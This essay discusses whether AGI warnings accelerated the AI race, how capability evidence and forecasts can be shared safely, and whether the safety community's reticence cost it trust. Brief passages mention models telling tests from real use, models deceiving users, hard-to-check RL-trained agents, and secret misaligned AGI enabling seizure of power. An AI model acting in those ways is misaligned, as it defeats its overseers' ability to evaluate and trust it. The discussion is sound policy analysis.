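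Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are an intermediate case. Armstrong and colleagues liken a team that does not know its own capability to real developers, who know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. Developers could learn something about that difficulty from a credible forecast that AGI is near, so in the model the forecast could do harm. But a public forecast would give all developers the same information, whereas the model treats each team's capability as independent of the others'.

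Warnings could also change the number of teams and the enmity between them. If each team knows its own capability and a warning attracts three newcomers to a race between two teams, the risk rises from 33% to 67%. If the same warning also halves the enmity, because the teams now see that they share a danger, the risk is 44%. If it halves the enmity without attracting anyone, the risk falls to 19%. Whether warnings help therefore depends on two effects that nobody has measured, and the history of the companies is the nearest thing to evidence about them.

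### How AGI believers helped start DeepMind

DeepMind got its first large investment through Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle. Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel there and secured his backing, according to an account on LittleSis. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky had inspired another of the founders and profoundly influenced Thiel's early AI investments.

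This help came when DeepMind had few other options. The newsletter The Breakdown recounts that a prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis his plan for solving intelligence was "just nonsense". In December 2010 Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, also invested, but he said in a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.

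Hassabis might have reached Thiel some other way. He later said he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and had planned to interest Thiel by talking about chess, according to Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*. But the conference gave him access to an investor who was already open to the idea of AGI, and very few investors were in 2010.

DeepMind is a poor example of a public warning causing a race, though. Yudkowsky's conference brought together people who were excited about AI as well as people who feared it, and it helped DeepMind by giving an ambitious founder a place to meet a rich believer in AGI. A newspaper article explaining why AGI might kill everyone would not have introduced them.

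### OpenAI and the belief that nobody could stop AI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI began largely as a response. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its CEO, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

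Altman ended up in the competition frame by a different route from the one Karnofsky described. Karnofsky's friend joins the race because they understand AI's power but miss its danger. Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Altman began his email by asking whether anyone could stop AI. A clearer explanation of the danger would probably not have changed his mind. He would have needed a believable plan for stopping Google and everyone else at the same time. The email may not reveal all his motives, since he was writing to a potential backer who already distrusted Google.

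Concern about safety also influenced how the founders planned the company. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. But he was willing to enter the race to build AGI before publicly asking governments to constrain it. He had been planning a letter calling for AI regulation, and in June 2015 he suggested releasing it only once the new laboratory was under way. He wanted to be able to say that starting the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

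The AI safety community later gave OpenAI money as well. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was meaningful for a young nonprofit but small compared with the billions of dollars Microsoft later invested.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was far outside the Overton window, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

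Altman knew why he had started OpenAI, so his statement is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the decision. Altman's larger claim is much less convincing, because it ranks a writer above the researchers who made neural networks work and the companies that built the chips. He also had a reason to enjoy making it, since Yudkowsky was the best-known critic of what he was doing.

By July 2023 Musk was starting a rival to OpenAI. The *Fortune* reporter Paige Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that shared human interests. Each apparently thought the world would be safer if he built it first.

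### Vance, China and a pause

Karnofsky's prediction about officials had a public test in 2025. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In the story, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace, and an arms race follows. In one ending humans go extinct, and in the other a few people gain power that nobody can take back.

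Vance read it. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he listed several dangers from AI and said "I'm worried about this stuff." Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not. The newsletter Faster, Please! reprinted part of the interview.

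Some readers thought this showed that *AI 2027* had failed. Its plot depends so heavily on a contest with a Chinese company that an official could easily take it as a reason to try to win. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president had discussed a pause at all, when American officials had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade.

The more favourable reading fits the dates better. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). *AI 2027* did not create his opposition to regulation, and he had almost certainly heard of competition with China before reading it. It may have made him take AI's power more seriously, which could push him towards either racing or caution.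 Nobody had publicly asked him Douthat's question before he read *AI 2027*, so we cannot tell which way he moved.

Like Altman ten years earlier, Vance accepted that AI was dangerous but doubted that everyone would stop. Kokotajlo's team has since tried to answer that doubt with a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway growth in AI's intelligence and verify that both are complying, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040 (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). A warning paired with such a plan gives officials an alternative to racing.

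The warnings of September 2026 produced both kinds of reaction within days. After Dario Amodei called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but also said it was important to stay ahead. Karnofsky had feared such responses. But *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that worry about catastrophe also put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments would have to discuss AI before they could reach any agreement on it.

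In a single essay, Amodei warned that people could lose control of AI and argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, for a better model to give it military dominance. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

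Combining the two messages also affects how people abroad hear the warning. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that has an interest in promoting this view. But if Chinese officials believe it, an American call for caution could increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous in the model.

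### ChatGPT and what nobody can know

Companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly attracted millions of users. By the following February, Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and put a chatbot into its search engine, and Google had announced a rival chatbot called Bard. Even executives who did not believe in AGI had reason to respond, because they could see that people wanted the product and that a competitor might take their customers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis told a Stanford audience in June 2026 that the result was "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He also pointed to rivalry between countries and worried about a race to the bottom between laboratories.

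Fears about AGI helped to create OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, so the race can't be blamed on commerce alone. But ChatGPT was based on the transformer, a network design from a 2017 Google paper on translation, and the academic work behind the deep learning boom did not depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released a successful chatbot eventually, but no one can say whether it would have taken one year longer or five, or whether that company would have employed as many people who worried about alignment.

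The surviving evidence may also exaggerate how often warnings led people to build AGI, because founding a company in response to a warning leaves emails, court records and records of investments, while deciding not to work on AI leaves almost nothing. But the evidence may also miss cases of acceleration, including those Karnofsky said he had seen and could not describe.

Even if we knew exactly how much the early talk sped up AGI development, we would not know whether it did more harm than good. Suppose it brought AGI forward by two years but also created most of the field of alignment research. We would still need to know how much that research reduces the danger and how much the community would have achieved with two more years and far fewer people. Karnofsky thought the world with more awareness was better, which is a reasonable guess.

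Still, the evidence suggests that the effect has changed over time. Around 2010, when the field was sceptical and had few investors, a conversation about AGI could bring in one of them, and such talk probably did speed up development. After ChatGPT, people could see that AI was powerful from the companies' own products and advertising. A researcher who keeps quiet now does little to stop the idea of an AGI race from spreading, and their silence mostly means that one fewer person argues for caution. The exception is a researcher who knows something that developers don't, such as technical reasons for thinking AGI is near.

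### Critics who think AGI talk is hype

Many people outside the AI safety community also want less talk about AGI, but mainly because they think the talk is false or serves the industry, rather than to protect a dangerous secret.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, published a reply to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. They argued that the letter spread hype about imaginary digital minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose more about how they built their systems and take responsibility for the results.

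This criticism combines claims about facts, attention and motives, and the evidence differs for each. The factual claim has weakened as AI systems have improved since 2023. Systems that can do much of a skilled person's work are harder to dismiss as imaginary, although this does not prove that they will escape human control.

The available experiments suggest that fear of extinction does not distract people from present harms, though the concern is still common and Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) raises the question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured people's concerns just after they read a short text, so they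 cannot show how a legislature divides its time.

The claim about motives has more force. A company that says its product might take over the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily capable, and investors may hear mainly the second part. Karnofsky made nearly the same point when he wrote that "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful". Regulation can also help established companies by making it expensive for others to enter the market. When the largest AI companies asked for limits again in December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted a description of them as "begging to be slowed down or stopped" and suggested that they might just want to block new competitors. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* had complained that none of the chief executives calling for restraint had said which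 model it would delay. But that article appeared only four days after Amodei's call, too soon to tell whether the executives meant it.

However, a claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and many of the people who warn about AGI don't profit from doing so. MIRI and ControlAI want governments to forbid the work that makes AI companies valuable. People can also judge a company's own proposals by whom they would burden. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would justify the critics' suspicion, but a limit on how quickly the most advanced models may improve would mainly restrict the companies asking for it.

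The critics' case also doesn't support people who privately believe that AGI is near but publicly say something milder. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to reveal more, and they objected to claims they thought were false, whereas these people think the claims are true.

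## Can someone explain why AGI may be near without saying how to build it?

The most convincing reason to expect AGI soon may be technical. In the late 2010s, some members of the AI safety community expected AGI soon because they believed the scaling hypothesis, the idea that existing kinds of neural network would become far more capable if companies made them much larger and trained them on more data. Many AI companies doubted it, so anyone who argued for it well was both warning that AGI might be near and telling companies how to spend their money. A researcher who withholds a capability idea may therefore also have to withhold their best reason for expecting AGI soon.

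One participant in a 2021 forum discussion thought that talk of short timelines had already done some harm. They believed it had influenced research on how models improve as they grow, and that this research had encouraged OpenAI to build much larger models, speeding up progress "by a decent amount". They still guessed that public discussion did more good than harm.

Another participant saw no problem with saying "timelines are short", but thought it dangerous to add "because the path to AGI is such-and-such" if the path was obscure, or if it was well known but widely doubted and the speaker had new evidence for it. The distinction is sensible, but listeners can't check a timeline given without reasons.

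### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who later described secrecy there, attacked such predictions in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam". It opens with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

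Taylor argued that such predictions benefit the people who make them. Entrepreneurs who promise quick results raise more money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Fear of a rival also attracts funding. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computing project in 1982, American companies and the Defense Department started large programmes in response. Some American scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to win government support. Taylor compared this to the claim that careful people had to build AGI first and discuss their strategy in private.

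She thought most of these people were engaged in motivated reasoning rather than consciously lying. She considered it possible, but unlikely, that some researchers had real private evidence.

Several readers thought she had looked for bias on only one side. One said somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines. Another pointed out that many AI researchers preferred distant dates because they feared losing credibility and funding when the excitement faded.

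The forecasting record since then also counts against Taylor's suspicion that people were exaggerating. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. For the most part, only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. But Taylor's complaint about secrecy still holds even if the secret reasons were good, because outsiders in 2019 could not tell whether they were.

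A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended keeping some reasons private. The employee argued that openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible would have had downsides, because scientists' opinions might have drawn on private information. Similarly, someone might expect AGI soon because they think two known technologies would work well together, and saying so would invite others to combine them. The employee admitted that someone who kept quiet might never learn if others had already tried the combination and failed.

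Even a general statement of strategy can give away details. A reply in the same discussion gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with cost savings that did not add up. Soviet planners inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they learned what that use was. If there had been a secret use, they might have found it by considering what the Americans knew.

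As a compromise, another reader proposed publishing the forecast and saying how much of it depends on reasons the forecaster won't share. A forecaster might say, for example, that 30% of their case came from private technical views and 70% from historical trends that anyone could examine. Taylor suggested showing the secret to someone both sides trust, who could then report how dangerous it was. Either would have been better than asking readers to take the forecast on trust, although judges both sides trust are hard to find.

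The reader also noticed that a wrong idea about how to build AGI does little harm if it gets out. Since forecasting AGI is very difficult, many of the reasons people kept secret were probably wrong, and those people probably overestimated the danger of sharing them.

### Christiano's case for publishing what models can do

After GPT-4's release in 2023, people could point to what existing systems did as evidence that AGI was near. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023), he argued for publishing more of that team's findings.

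The team tested agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them use tools and work through a task in steps. Christiano wanted the team to share its tasks, its results and a description of what the agents did well and badly. He would even share small improvements in how to build agents if the team could not easily separate them from the results.

Christiano thought much of the danger over the next few years came from people being taken by surprise. A company that underestimates its model may not protect it properly against theft, or may assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI systems can do. He believed realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that sharing such information did 5 to 10 times as much good as harm.

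He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. People who build language models already have a good sense of their abilities, so published results mostly inform everybody else. The companies were also growing so fast that they were running short of chips and trained staff, and more enthusiasm would not quickly produce either. Simple ideas also spread anyway, and within two months of GPT-3's release, people outside OpenAI had discovered several times, independently, that they could have it write out its reasoning step by step.

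Christiano also argued that some acceleration is partly offset by slower progress later. If companies neglect agents now, they will be able to improve them rapidly later, when the underlying models are more powerful and there is more money to spend. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also thought that an extra day once AI was very powerful was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would have realistic systems to study. On those estimates, the gain and the loss are equal. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown, which puts the result between a net loss of one 2023 day and a net gain of 0.8.

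Christiano still discouraged people from deliberately speeding up agents, and he thought the argument about later slowdowns applied less well to making the language models themselves more efficient. He said he would become more sceptical about sharing if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it.

Open Philanthropy found little opposition that September, when it was deciding whether to fund research on what language models could do in the real world. It asked 47 senior people who worked on AI risk whether this would be good or bad overall. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, 4 had no idea and 1 leaned negative. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and 11 of the 30 said they first felt torn or thought it was complicated. Still, the survey is much better evidence of what the community thought than one researcher's impression.

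Nate Soares worried that testing AI systems for dangerous abilities would create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do when a test found one. If he was right, sharing the test results would do less good than Christiano expected, even if it did no harm.

Christiano's claim that agents were unusually safe drew more criticism. He expected them to work through steps that people could read and judge. One critic replied that companies would instead use reinforcement learning to reward agents for success at long tasks, which would make the agents hard to check. Todd now lists reinforcement learning among the four main drivers of AI progress, which supports the critic. The critic still favoured sharing information about what models could do. People need to know about dangerous abilities whether or not agents are a safe way to build AI.

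Another reader feared that companies would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluations team had already done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Christiano was writing mainly about models that outsiders could already use. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worried more about models that companies had not announced. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guessed that the public typically learned of a new ability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and government intervention.

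A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would probably trust a misaligned system. If the system obeyed them, they could use it to take power over everyone else.

He had opposed openness because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to learn of an American AGI project even if the American public did not. The Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project was still hiding it from Congress.

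Kokotajlo had also come to think that he had treated openness too simply, as a choice between secrecy and releasing everything. His compromise is to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. The public would know what the latest systems could do and could criticise the people in charge of them. He suggested that companies should:

- publish their best internal results once their models pass agreed scores
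- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally
- publish a "safety case" explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without permission.

He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and was less confident in these particular measures than in the general argument. One reader thought the measures would speed up other American companies considerably by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise money. Rivals might also train their own models on these models' answers, which is known as distillation. Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening, but that without a credible source the public could dismiss it as hype.

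The three proposals carry different risks. A safety case mostly explains why a company thinks its system is under control, which would not help a rival build a similar system. A list of scores shows that something is possible and might persuade investors to fund another attempt. Giving thousands of researchers access would expose much more, so its safety depends on how well the company can limit and monitor what they do.

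### Which evidence warns people, and which helps developers?

Evidence is safer to publish if it describes what AI can do but not how somebody achieved it. The following table applies this to five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the public learns | How it could help a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in published test scores | How quickly AI is improving | Very little, because developers follow the same scores |
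| Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour | That a danger exists in a real system | Slightly, though the exact instructions and software could help more |
| Forecasts | When AGI may arrive, with reasons people can check if the data are public | Very little, unless the forecast reveals an untested technical idea |
| Results from unreleased models | What may soon be widely available | By showing what is possible and how far ahead a rival is |
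| Training methods | Almost nothing, for most people | By showing how to build a stronger system |

People can often publish a warning without the part that helps developers. Evaluators can report a score but keep the test questions private, which also prevents companies from training their models on them. Researchers who catch a model deceiving its users can describe what it did without publishing every detail of the setup. This is harder when the warning is that a new training method works surprisingly well, and in such cases Kokotajlo's compromise is most likely to conflict with a policy of withholding capability ideas.

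### A forecast from public data

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) based its scenario partly on "experience at OpenAI", which outsiders could not examine, and also on trends, war games and comments from experts. A later report from the same team, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relies much more on published measurements.

Its main data came from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR originally found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an agent that could do one-hour tasks would need about seven and a half doublings, or a little over four years, to handle a task that takes a month of full-time work. Anyone can do this calculation, and it doesn't show how to achieve the next doubling.

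Kokotajlo's team used a more complicated model to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, after adding results from newer models and revising some of their estimates, they reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Other people could see where the forecast was weak and test it by changing its numbers, whereas in 2019 Taylor could only guess at an organisation's motives. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they are weak evidence about projects that take months. A researcher who built a simpler model warned that changing the team's assumption about whether the doublings get faster could move the Automated Coder from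 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses" and added evidence from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.

People can also check old forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, and preliminary data in July raised this to about 75%. But other forecasters had moved a long way towards their view. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system went from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026 (*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

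Some of the most important evidence now comes from inside the companies. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had changed their minds largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. A company could narrow that range by regularly publishing how much its own AI speeds up its research, without revealing how to build the AI.

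## Has silence cost the AI safety community public trust?

Voters and officials can check a published trend, but they have to take most of what they hear about AGI on trust. If they learn that an expert kept quiet about a grave belief, they may discount what the expert says next and look for a hidden motive. This has probably happened among some of the journalists, officials and researchers who follow the AI safety community closely, but it is much less clear whether it has happened among the wider public.

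### How a withheld belief weakens a later warning

Suppose half of all experts think AI is gravely dangerous and half think the danger is mild. If they all say what they think, a listener can rely on both warnings and reassurances. But if the listener learns that half of the worried experts publicly call the danger mild, reassurances become less credible, since one in three reassuring experts is privately worried. Warnings should remain just as credible, because only worried experts give them.

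Understatement directly makes experts' reassurances less credible, but it makes their warnings less credible only if listeners conclude that experts choose their words for effect. Somebody who would understate a danger to seem respectable might also overstate one to win a grant or get a law passed. If unworried experts exaggerate so often that they are as likely to give warnings as worried experts are, listeners learn nothing from a warning.

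In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, criticised its emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. He said an outside observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations", especially when they lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, argues that years of closed-door work gave the community "an aura of opacity" and led to distrust from all sides. The evidence is mostly remarks by officials and campaigners. One of them, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the community is "Who are you guys?" People can't feel misled by experts they have never heard of, so any loss of trust is probably concentrated among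 insiders and officials.

### Declining to speak, changing the subject and denying a belief

Suppose an adviser who privately fears human extinction meets a minister to discuss fraud committed with AI. The adviser could keep quiet about extinction in several ways:

- Decline to speak. The adviser says that they have views on longer-term risks but would rather not discuss them. This is roughly what Conjecture's "meta-honesty" required.
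- Stress a lesser concern. The adviser talks only about fraud, hoping that a law against it will also slow AI down.
- Deny the belief. The minister asks whether the adviser is really worried about extinction, and the adviser says no.

A minister who later learns the truth has good reason to disregard an adviser who lied, but little to hold against one who declined to answer. An adviser who stressed a lesser concern is harder to judge, because people can sincerely care about two harms and raise the one their audience has time for. One test is whether the adviser would still support the fraud law if AI posed no risk of extinction. If not, the adviser gave the minister an argument they did not find persuasive themselves.

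Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign to brief lawmakers, considers tactical speech dishonest even when it is true. He applied this standard to the British government's AI Security Institute, arguing that if its staff care mainly about extinction, its report on AI trends should have mentioned extinction.

### The deepfakes campaign

Alfour's own organisation, ControlAI, has faced this charge. Before it concentrated on superintelligence, it ran several short campaigns, partly to get its funding started. One was about deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people. ControlAI warned on the campaign page that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice recording.

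In February 2026, when Alfour accused the community of avoiding the subject of extinction, a critic on LessWrong brought up ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes. The critic said the campaign's page exaggerated the problem, relied on cherry-picked statistics and offered "vibes" in place of arguments, and guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith because its real aim was to slow AI. The critic also thought that if there were no risk of extinction, substantially regulating AI because of deepfakes would obviously do more harm than good.

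Alfour replied that the page did make arguments, in language meant for the public, and that the full case was in a separate policy report. He said that deepfakes make scams and identity theft much easier, and that people use them to make pornography of others without their consent. Most people find this abhorrent and would want action even if they had never heard of extinction risk. He asked which parts of the text overstated the danger, and invited the critic to make the case against regulation, a case he said he had never seen.

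This is a reasonable defence of the campaign's content, since the harms were real and many people with no interest in AGI want laws against them. But the critic had also asked why ControlAI chose this subject, and showing that deepfakes are harmful does not answer that. Alfour had partly answered it in the same essay. He listed the deepfakes work among the early campaigns through which ControlAI had "engaged with" the habit of avoidance he was attacking, and said that ControlAI therefore knew the habit first-hand.

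The critic had no direct evidence of bad faith and presented the accusation as a guess. Still, the exchange shows how stressing a lesser concern can hurt a group later. By 2026 ControlAI was among the bluntest groups in the field, yet someone who shared its fears about AI was citing an old campaign as a reason to doubt its honesty. ControlAI could have protected itself by adding a sentence to the campaign page saying that it also worried about much larger dangers from AI. Readers who wanted a law against deepfakes would still have had the same reasons to support one.

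### Safety-funded staff in Washington

Accusations of a hidden agenda reached a much larger audience in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

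Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico, "It's all kind of hidden". He feared that lawmakers would adopt policies without knowing about conflicts of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Other critics pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that might benefit if Congress required licences to build advanced AI.

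Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He called the idea that it acted for financial gain "misguided", and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Horizon's director said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Both pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress.

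Some details made these answers less convincing. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the document does not prove that anyone screened applicants. But Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about catastrophic risks. Horizon's director also did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

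In April 2023, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded, emailed a plan for licensing AI to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep the document and his name "off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not yet final, which is a common reason for keeping a draft private, but the request still looks like concealment to a suspicious reader.

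Critics' complaints about secrecy were mainly about who paid the people giving advice. Reporters could find many of the fellows on Horizon's own website, and the fellows' funders had not hidden their belief in catastrophe. Venkatasubramanian complained that the network was telling lawmakers to be "scared out of your mind", which is the opposite of playing down AGI prospects. The coverage is therefore good evidence that unclear funding invites suspicion, but weaker evidence about whether withholding beliefs loses public trust.

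Fortune (2023) repeated the story within days, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later made the same complaints. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members fund and staff much of AI safety research.

### Suspicion after the warnings of 2026

More openness has not ended the accusations. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in a Stanford student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI. As part of the evidence, Wang used old jobs, political donations, forum accounts and funders to link the movement to two organisations behind an open letter, which 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. But the letter had acknowledged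 both organisations' support, and one of them had published its funders. These disclosures allowed readers to check the connections, but did not prevent a charge of secret coordination.

Some of the people making such charges have interests of their own. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI into nine lines of attack. All nine increased sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, although others had no known ties. Johnston accepted that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism. The timing suggests that the outspoken warnings set off these attacks. Earlier silence may have given the attackers material, but companies that oppose regulation would have had a reason to attack anyway.

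Ben Goertzel's reaction to Coxon's resignation is closer to an ordinary loss of trust. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, at first took it more or less at face value, as the story of a programmer alarmed by his own work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he reported learning that Coxon had belonged to an organised group worried about AGI before joining OpenAI or Anthropic. He still thought Coxon's fear was sincere, but now saw the resignation as part of a media strategy.

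Part of that discount is reasonable. When someone leaves a lab frightened, it is stronger evidence that they saw something frightening there if they arrived unconcerned. But Coxon's history doesn't make his arguments about AI any better or worse. Goertzel is also only one commentator, and he already disagreed with Coxon about AGI, so his change of mind can't show how many others reacted the same way.

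### Experiments on candour

The strongest experimental evidence that candour builds trust comes from research on vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared vague messages with open ones that described either good or bad features of a vaccine. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

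In experiments on vaccine communication, openness about a vaccine's bad features could make people less willing to take it, but it increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, and it did not make them more willing to be vaccinated. It therefore did not bring the kind of influence that members of the AI safety community expected in return for some candour when they softened their message.

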